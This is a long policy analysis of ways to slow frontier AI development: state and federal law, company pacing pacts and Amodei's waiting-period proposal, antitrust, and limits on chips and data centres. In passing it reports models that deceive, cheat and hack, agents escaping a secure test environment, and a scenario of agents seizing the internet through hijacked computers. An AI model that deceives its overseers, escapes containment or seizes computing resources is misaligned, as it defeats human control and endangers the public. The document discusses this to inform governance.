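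A law's design affects how much of this opposition it provokes. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, an investor's newsletter post, that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips. Nvidia and its shareholders have less reason to fight a rule that stops a model only when its abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, because such a rule would not directly reduce that demand.

### Should federal law override the states?

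State legislatures have passed the only binding American laws specifically on frontier models. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's law allows 72 hours for reporting. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, which is one two-millionth of the valuation Anthropic was seeking.

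Many in the industry want Congress to override state AI laws. They reasonably argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and could not easily build fifty versions of it. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order Trump signed in December 2025 aims to curtail them mainly through lawsuits and pressure over federal funds. The White House (2026) also proposed a national policy framework, which was still a proposal in July.

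This dispute makes it harder to pass any federal safety law. Cruz insists that federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposes overriding those laws if the federal standard is too weak. For people who want restraint, a weak federal law that overrides the states could be worse than no law, so they have reason to block the kind of bill Republicans are most likely to accept. Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a minimum standard that states can exceed.

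The patchwork of state laws is also less of a problem for frontier models than for AI in general. California and New York have similar requirements, and companies with enough money to train a frontier model can afford to file reports in both states.

### The China objection

Johnson opposed a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", and Cruz also describes AI as an economic and ideological race. The risk of falling behind China is the most serious objection to a halt in the United States alone. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) sympathises with calls for restraint but thinks that a global pause is unachievable without Beijing's participation. He attributes the American lead mainly to better access to compute, an advantage that China is determined to erase.

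However, politicians use the objection against much milder measures. Cruz raised competition with China while blocking a bill on testing, standards and incident reports, which would delay American companies very little. Johnson's position is also inconsistent. He told American companies to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to, but a voluntary slowdown would reduce the country's lead just as much as one imposed by Congress.

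### Would safety rules protect the biggest companies?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In an October post, he attacked a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the draft covered any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

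A fixed compute threshold that covers only the leading developers today will cover much smaller companies later. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and a training run of that size gets cheaper every year as chips improve. Compliance also takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If it costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. Legislators could raise the threshold regularly or add a revenue test, as California does by applying its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

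Amodei set out proposals for legislation on 30 November, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks again called them regulatory capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei presents the rules as a continuation of the company's founding purpose of reducing the risk from everyone's models, not just its own. He also wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. He now prefers to pace development with limits based on what a model can do rather than caps on compute. If a capability test also decided which companies the law covered, it would address much of Sacks's complaint, because a start-up with a harmless model would be exempt however much compute it had used.

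The capture theory does not fit the companies' behaviour very well. If safety rules mainly protected large companies, most large companies should want them. Yet the essay OpenAI's leaders published on the same day as Amodei's also called for limits but, as Parekh notes, named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its rivals, perhaps because it already does much of what the law would require. But Amodei is asking for a government agency with the power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. A company that only wanted to burden start-ups could have asked for something far less risky to itself.

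The charge of regulatory capture also applies to the Accord, which Sacks praised as companies "accepting responsibility". Under the Accord, the largest developers set their own standards and hire their own auditors. This fits the textbook meaning of capture more closely than a law does, because Congress can amend a law and courts can review it.

### What the midterms changed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Governors who had campaigned for tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh, who calls the result an "AI earthquake".

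That probably overstates AI's part in the congressional results. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. Voters also had other grievances, including a 79 percent rise in the market price of gasoline over the year to mid-October. AI more plausibly affected the races for governor, where the issues were electricity bills and local construction. Data centres reverse Olson's pattern, because their burdens fall on particular communities whose residents can organise, while the benefits go elsewhere. But someone who votes against a data centre next door may not mind if a company builds it in another state, and may have no opinion about superintelligence.

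The election removes one obstacle. From January 2027, Johnson and Cruz will no longer decide which bills reach a vote, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Unless he changes his mind or accepts AI rules as part of a larger deal, a strong federal limit is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. That is 25 months after December 2026, which is longer than Gan's 18-month takeoff.

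### When the government moved quickly

The federal government can act much faster when it does not need Congress. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models. Goldstein reports that the department cited national security concerns without defining them.

The likely legal basis is export control law, under which giving certain technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The Commerce Department can restrict a single company's exports by letter, without a vote or public comment, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022.

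In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects private communications and had told the government about them. According to Digg's summary, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. The White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

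Officials could move quickly in both cases because they were dealing with one or two companies and either already had the legal power or, in the NSA's case, simply asked. They also saw the danger as part of their ordinary work of keeping technology from foreign rivals and protecting codes. Neither measure threatened the industry's growth, so no broad coalition opposed it.

A president who wanted to halt large training runs could try something similar. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their largest runs. Using it to stop them would be a much bigger step, and the companies would sue. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. Even an eight-week halt might give Congress time to act in an emergency.

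Trump insists that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". If he is right, D, the time taken to decide, could be just days. R would then be the bottleneck, because the response would depend on when Trump recognised the danger. In September he was calling it a hoax.

### Waking up to the power and not the danger

The "valley" argument is that leaders' partial understanding of AI could be worse than none, whereas many advocates of a slowdown assume that leaders will restrain AI once they take it seriously. While leaders think of AI as an ordinary industry, public anger about jobs or electricity can still slow it down. Once they see AI as a source of decisive military power, they treat China as the threat and push ahead, and national security overrides the public's objections. This middle stage is the valley, where safety is lowest. Leaders become cautious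 only if they come to believe that a superintelligence would endanger whichever country built it.

Shared concern about nuclear weapons has led to agreement in some cases but not others. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The United States and the Soviet Union both understood how destructive the bomb was, but neither trusted the other enough to agree, and an arms race followed. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences, having concluded that a race to build them would leave both less safe.

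Several events of 2026 fit the descent into the valley. After Anthropic revealed how well Mythos could hack, it reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. The June order denied foreigners access to Anthropic's models but left the company free to build stronger ones. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", a name that reflects its power, but he also vowed not to "stifle" it.

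If the argument is right, campaigners who tell US officials how powerful AI will be may speed up the race unless they also persuade them that nobody can yet control it. In Grace's game, players who think disaster is unlikely enough will build AI, no matter how well they understand what the winner gains.

But understanding does not have to come in that order, and security officials do not always favour speed. For national security reasons, Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing before companies release frontier models. The NSA's request is stronger evidence, because the agency asked American companies to stop a line of research that they were leading. It did so once it saw the research itself as a hazard, even though rivals might make the same discoveries.

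## Slowdowns agreed among AI companies

AI companies could slow down long before Congress forced them to. A handful of executives control the largest training runs, so D, the time taken to decide, could be as short as one meeting. Several of those executives say they want to go slower but keep going because the others do.

### Why each company keeps going

Suppose two equally strong companies would each earn 10 if both slowed down. A company that continues while its rival slows takes 6 from the rival by winning its customers. Each company that continues also makes a disaster more likely, which costs both companies an expected 4. Your company's result is then:

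| | Rival slows | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 10 | 0 |
| You continue | 12 | 2 |

Both companies would rather slow down together and get 10 than continue together and get 2. But whatever the rival does, your company gets 2 more by continuing than by slowing down. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies in July 2026.

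The numbers are only an illustration. In general, a company does better by continuing whenever it expects to take more from its rival (here 6) than it expects to lose from the danger it adds (here 4). If that loss rose above 6, each company would slow down even if the other did not, much as in Grace's game when disaster is very likely. A disaster would also hurt billions of people outside the companies, but neither company's payoff includes their losses. Companies may therefore continue at a level of danger that the public would reject.

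A legal rule can change the outcome directly. If inspectors catch half of all violations and the fine is more than 4, a company that continues loses more in fines, on average, than the 2 it gains. Each company then does best by slowing down, whatever its rival does.

Repeated dealing can work without a law. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new model, and each slows down until the other cheats, after which it never slows down again. If δ is the chance of another round, keeping the promise pays when

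10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.2. That is an easy condition to meet in an ordinary industry. It is harder to meet late in a takeoff, because a company that expects its next model to settle the race has no later rounds to worry about.

Both solutions need outside checks, since nobody can punish undetected cheating. If a company could cheat for three rounds before its rival found out, δ would have to be at least 0.58.

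### From an open letter to public agreement

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which outsiders would be able to verify. No leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. There were no inspectors or penalties to enforce the pause, so each company faced the incentives in the table.

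It also did not tie the pause to any test of what the models could do. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early plan for developers to pause together, would have based the decision on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a developer should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that agreement did not produce a pact either.

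Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the extra time from a slowdown would be useful, since newer models could deceive, cheat and hack, and researchers could study how they came to do so.

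In June 2026 Anthropic asked for the option to pause but did not propose using it yet. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes the company's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let "the least cautious actors" catch up. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine, and that Musk would never slow down. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown would work.

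The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July with 1,224 signatures. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause but did want the ability to slow down later, with a neutral party to confirm that every company was doing so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

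OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a first-day count of signers, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior staff signed at higher rates, and xAI was conspicuously missing. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, and Willison (2026) lists Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, among the signers.

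The letter drew a broad range of signers partly because its wording is vague. Soares complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of today's hacking incidents while many signers have human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but thinks that was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signers.

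Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California wanted the companies to go further. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They want the companies to negotiate the framework together and third parties to verify it, and they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. In the payoff table's terms, they asked for a joint slowdown with outside checks but no legal penalty.

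Nine days after the legislators' statement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The other is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar goals but greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps:

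- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. This was a remarkable change from 2023, but agreeing with the essay did not commit any of them to a particular speed.

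### What Amodei proposed in November

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five main elements instead:

| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
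| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Small |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block releases, training and internal use | Large if the government uses the power |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get roughly the access of employees | None directly, but cheating becomes easier to detect |
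| Speed limit | A significantly more capable model waits before it helps to improve later ones | A few months in total |
| Pacing the frontier | A model past a capability threshold cannot go ahead unless safety and security have improved to match | Depends on the thresholds |

The effects in the last column follow from how each rule would work and are not Amodei's estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a further condition, that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness.

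The newest idea is a speed limit, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a new model must not be used to improve the abilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's reasoning. AI already helps to build AI in many harmless ways, such as writing code to filter data, and at the other extreme a model could design its successor with no human involvement. A law that banned "recursive self-improvement" would have to draw a line between the two. The waiting period avoids this because it bars the new model from all such work.

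Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it from the start. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls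 these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

### How much time would the waits add?

The statistician Olle Häggström mocks the 14-day promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 days almost a year.

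Even these totals are too high, because research does not stop during a wait. The company carries on with its previous model and loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given it. If research runs at speed s₁ with the old model and s₂ with the new one, a wait of w days delays the next generation by

w × (1 − s₁/s₂)

provided that each generation takes longer to develop than the wait. A new model that makes research 1.25 times as fast turns a 60-day wait into a 12-day delay. One that doubles the speed turns it into a 30-day delay. Over six generations the delays add up as follows:

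| Wait after each model | If all research stopped | If each model makes research 1.25 times as fast | If each model doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days | 270 days |

The wait therefore slows progress most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is also when a runaway takeoff is most likely. In that respect, Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor is fair. But if a company could use one model to develop the next in under 60 days, the formula's condition would no longer hold. The waits for successive models would overlap, and the totals in the table would not apply.

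More detailed simulations give similar results. Gould and Bostock ran both waits through the AI Futures Project's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
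|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The same group estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers keep working while they wait, so the run can start with better methods. The measure that looks like the biggest sacrifice for Anthropic may therefore do the least to slow AI, but it could still be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the model.

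Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not provide that much time. They find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days for each day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for a 14-day wait. If this ratio kept falling as waits got longer, a one-year delay would take a wait of more than 174 days. The agency in Amodei's plan could impose a wait that long, but only by going well beyond the plan's starting figure.

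All these simulations rely on one group's model, so they do not confirm one another. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might be able to avoid waiting by dividing one big advance into several small ones. The delays also matter more if little time is left to prepare. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. If so, two months would be a noticeable share of the remaining time.

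### Who checks, and who follows?

Nobody outside Anthropic can see which model its researchers are using on a given day. Embedded evaluators could if they had the access Amodei describes, and he says they have begun work. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, evaluators can currently work at an AI company only with its permission. The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic also showed that evaluators may learn things they cannot tell the public.

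A rival has even less information: OpenAI would need to trust METR's word that Anthropic was waiting, and then decide whether to wait as well. No other frontier company was known to have adopted the same waiting period by 2 December, but that was only two days after the second essay, which is too soon to judge. OpenAI has stopped training for a different reason. A headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that in late September the company was pausing training for a second time, after agents again escaped from a secure test environment. A company has its own reasons to fix a system that keeps escaping, and it can end such a pause as soon as the repair is done, however far ahead or behind its rivals are.

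Anthropic's decision to go first looks irrational in the payoff table, since a company that slows alone gets 0. Amodei explains the decision by saying that good practices spread through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If enough researchers did this, a company that refused to slow down would lose staff, and the payoff from continuing would fall below 12. Judging by the numbers from July, this pressure exists but is uneven, since very few of Google DeepMind's employees had signed and xAI was missing. It is probably better at getting companies to publish a safety report than at getting them to give up months of progress.

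Going first also has a limited downside. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic is burning part of its lead. It can repeat this only while it still has a lead or while others do the same.

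### Does antitrust law allow an agreement?

Each AI company could promise to slow down if the others do, but American antitrust law makes that promise risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could well violate it.

Amodei wrote that the government would have to permit some of these discussions. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). On 18 September, six days after the first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the executives' public statements and the July letter. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company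 slowing down on its own, and Fortune adds that they accept companies' right to ask the government for regulation.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is fairly safe legally because the company adopted it alone. If OpenAI independently copied the wait, that would not normally be enough to prove an illegal agreement. The legal risk comes from making one company's restraint conditional on another's, but a company that doesn't want to slow down alone needs that condition.

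Companies that agree to slow AI development have the same incentives as members of a price-fixing cartel. They do better if they all keep to the agreement, but each can gain by breaking it. A court cannot tell the two kinds of agreement apart by their incentives, so it has to look at what the agreement covers. Competitors have often presented agreements that protected their profits as safety measures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

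An exemption from antitrust law could allow such agreements. Senators tried to add one to a defense bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies also approached federal regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

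The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about a special exemption, and most opposed it. Many wanted official guidance instead, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. This could be much faster than an act of Congress if the department wanted to help. But a letter would not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing.

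The companies may also have more legal freedom to coordinate than they suggest. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several ways to do joint safety work, with different degrees of protection. Sharing test methods or incident reports is much easier to defend than agreeing not to train better models before a set date, but only such an agreement would directly solve the incentive problem. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid the antitrust question, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

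### Are the leaders protecting their position?

A joint slowdown could suit the companies that are already ahead, since they would spend less on the race and have less reason to fear being overtaken by newcomers. Law360 reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Sacks makes a similar accusation about Anthropic's legislative proposals.

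The request for a broad exemption is the best evidence for this view. Companies that wanted only a pact on waiting periods could ask for a narrow ruling permitting that one restriction. Investors also did not treat Anthropic's delays as a serious sacrifice. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

A company trying to preserve its lead would be unlikely to choose Anthropic's version of the waiting period. It applies only when a model advances the frontier, so a company that is catching up does not have to wait. The leader must delay using its best model for research while a follower can use its own at once, which narrows the gap between them. The state legislators also asked for a joint slowdown, although they had no shares to protect and the industry had spent money to defeat one of them.

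Anthropic's delays are only modest evidence of its sincerity. The company accepted them before any rival did and moved some of its most senior capability researchers to safety work. But on the available estimates, these measures together would delay superintelligence by only five or six weeks, even if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff.

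## Legal limits on chips, data centres and research computing

A company can end a voluntary wait whenever it likes, but a legal limit on hardware is harder to escape because nobody can train a model on chips they do not own and cannot rent. Such limits also appeal to people who have never thought about superintelligence. In 2026 American towns and counties passed hundreds of measures restricting data centres, mostly out of concern about electricity, water and noise.

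### Where the supply chain is narrow

ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for the mirrors in them. The chipmakers Samsung and Intel may be a few years behind TSMC, and the Chinese company SMIC is further behind. TSMC's methods are hard to steal because no single employee knows all of them. AI chips also need very fast memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

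Ownership of the finished chips is also fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Electricity is the hardest input to control through suppliers, because thousands of utilities sell it and some developers install their own gas turbines.

| Step | Main suppliers or owners | How soon a cut-off would slow AI |
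|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, with Zeiss | Years, because factories keep the machines they have |
| Chip factories | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Months, once developers have installed the chips already made |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Months |
| Data centres | Five American companies own most of the compute | One to two years for a ban on new sites, at once for a shutdown |
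| Electricity | Many utilities, and developers' own generators | One to two years for new connections, at once for a disconnection |

Restricting lithography machines involves the fewest companies but takes the longest to affect AI. It might have no effect during an 18-month takeoff, so governments that want a quick result have to act on chips or data centres.

The industry is growing so fast that the starting date of any limit matters a great deal. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, finds that the record for a single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

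Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The data centre figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

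### Six ways to limit computing

| Instrument | What it slows | When it takes effect | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign developers | At once for new sales, then gradually as the buyer's old chips fall behind | Lost sales, and a reason for the buyer to build its own industry |
| Data centre moratorium | Everything that would run in new buildings | After one to two years | Dearer computing for harmless uses, lost local tax revenue |
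| Cap on new gigawatts | Growth in total computing | After one to two years | The same, and probably a fall in share prices |
| Caps on research compute | Work on more capable models | As soon as companies have to obey | Less useful research, intrusive accounting |
| Remote shutdown | Nothing until someone uses it | Within minutes, on chips that have the feature | A target for hackers and a tool for abuse |
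| Dismantling chip production | Everything that needs advanced chips | Within months for new supply, longer for installed chips | The largest economic loss of the six |

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Export controls are the only instrument on the list that governments have already used at scale, though smugglers have got around them. The controls do not slow American developers, and when chips are scarce they may even speed them up by leaving more chips for American companies to buy.

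The venture capitalist Albert Wenger, in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. This is a coarse measure, but he argues that it would significantly delay recursive self-improvement, which requires huge additions of capacity. He also thinks AI companies would benefit, because their customers are years away from making full use of current models, and a slowdown would let revenue catch up while construction spending fell. He expects the stock market to fall, but thinks it better for this to happen now than after more borrowing. Chipmakers would probably lose most, since their sales depend on the construction.

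A limit on gigawatts only loosely limits compute. If new chips did 40 percent more computing per watt each year, an owner who replaced old chips with new ones could double a site's compute in about two years without using more power. The limit would have to tighten over time or also apply to chips.

Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, objects that limits on data centres hit the wrong target. They restrict the use of AI as much as its development, and they restrict specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, along with general-purpose models. Calero would limit the compute that each company spends on research, in three layers:

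- a hard cap on the company's total research compute in a year
- a tax on research compute that rises as the company approaches the cap, with no tax on small users
- a separate cap on any single training run, so that a company cannot put its whole allowance into one enormous model

The limit covers all research computing because final training runs use only about a tenth of it, an estimate that rests largely on one company in one year. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for customers and 60 for research, including about 6 for final training runs. A pause on large training runs leaves the other 54 research units free for experiments, through which the company finds most of its better methods. A cap of 30 units on all research would halve the experiments too.

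Companies could get a higher compute cap by showing regulators that they can manage faster progress safely, which would reward safety work. Calero also suggests that parts of the system tighten automatically when measured progress crosses a threshold. That would eliminate most of the decision time, D, during an emergency.

A company could cheat by labelling research as customer use or by splitting into several firms. Inspectors could roughly check research use by subtracting customer use from the company's total compute, but this works only if the company reports customer use honestly. Even an honest company would have trouble classifying some work, such as generating artificial training data. The cap also restricts only the leaders, so smaller rivals can catch up, which may make the race closer. For unemployment, Calero instead recommends a tax on AI use that rises with the system's ability,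 since job losses depend on how widely companies deploy AI.

Remote shutdown would shorten I, the time taken to carry out a decision. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend building off switches into AI chips and preparing emergency procedures for large data centres, just as engineers design nuclear reactors to shut down fast. They call this a cheap extra and not a solution, because a warning may never come or people may ignore it. Most chips already in use lack such a switch, but if the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had one, chips with switches would provide 60 percent of all compute after one year and 84 percent after two. Emergency procedures would cover the older chips, since an operator can cut the power to the building that houses them.

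The machine-learning researcher David Krueger goes furthest, proposing that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them under a verified international agreement. Governments could compensate the companies and pay a generous premium to anyone who hands in an unrecorded chip. They might also have to monitor the specialists who know how to rebuild the industry. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. Calero leaves limits on chip factories out of his plan because he expects overwhelming collateral damage. Factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so the damage would depend on whether governments closed whole plants or only stopped them from making AI chips.

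Krueger's plan works best if governments adopt it early. Each year, more chips exist, more companies know how to make them, and the same AI capabilities require less computing power, which makes each chip that governments miss more dangerous.

### The revolt against data centres

Of these six instruments, the data centre moratorium has by far the most public support. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, from zoning rules to outright bans. On 3 November, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria among the results. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell,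 2026) describes partial bans in four Ohio communities that apply only to data centres using more than 25 megawatts. An October poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans would support a temporary ban on new construction.

State governments followed. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium on data centres, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in early June (Dalban (2026), *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that pauses new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study the effects on the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch (2026), *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The pause lasts up to a year, and it halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide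 Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). In December campaigners were urging Hochul to sign a stricter law (Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

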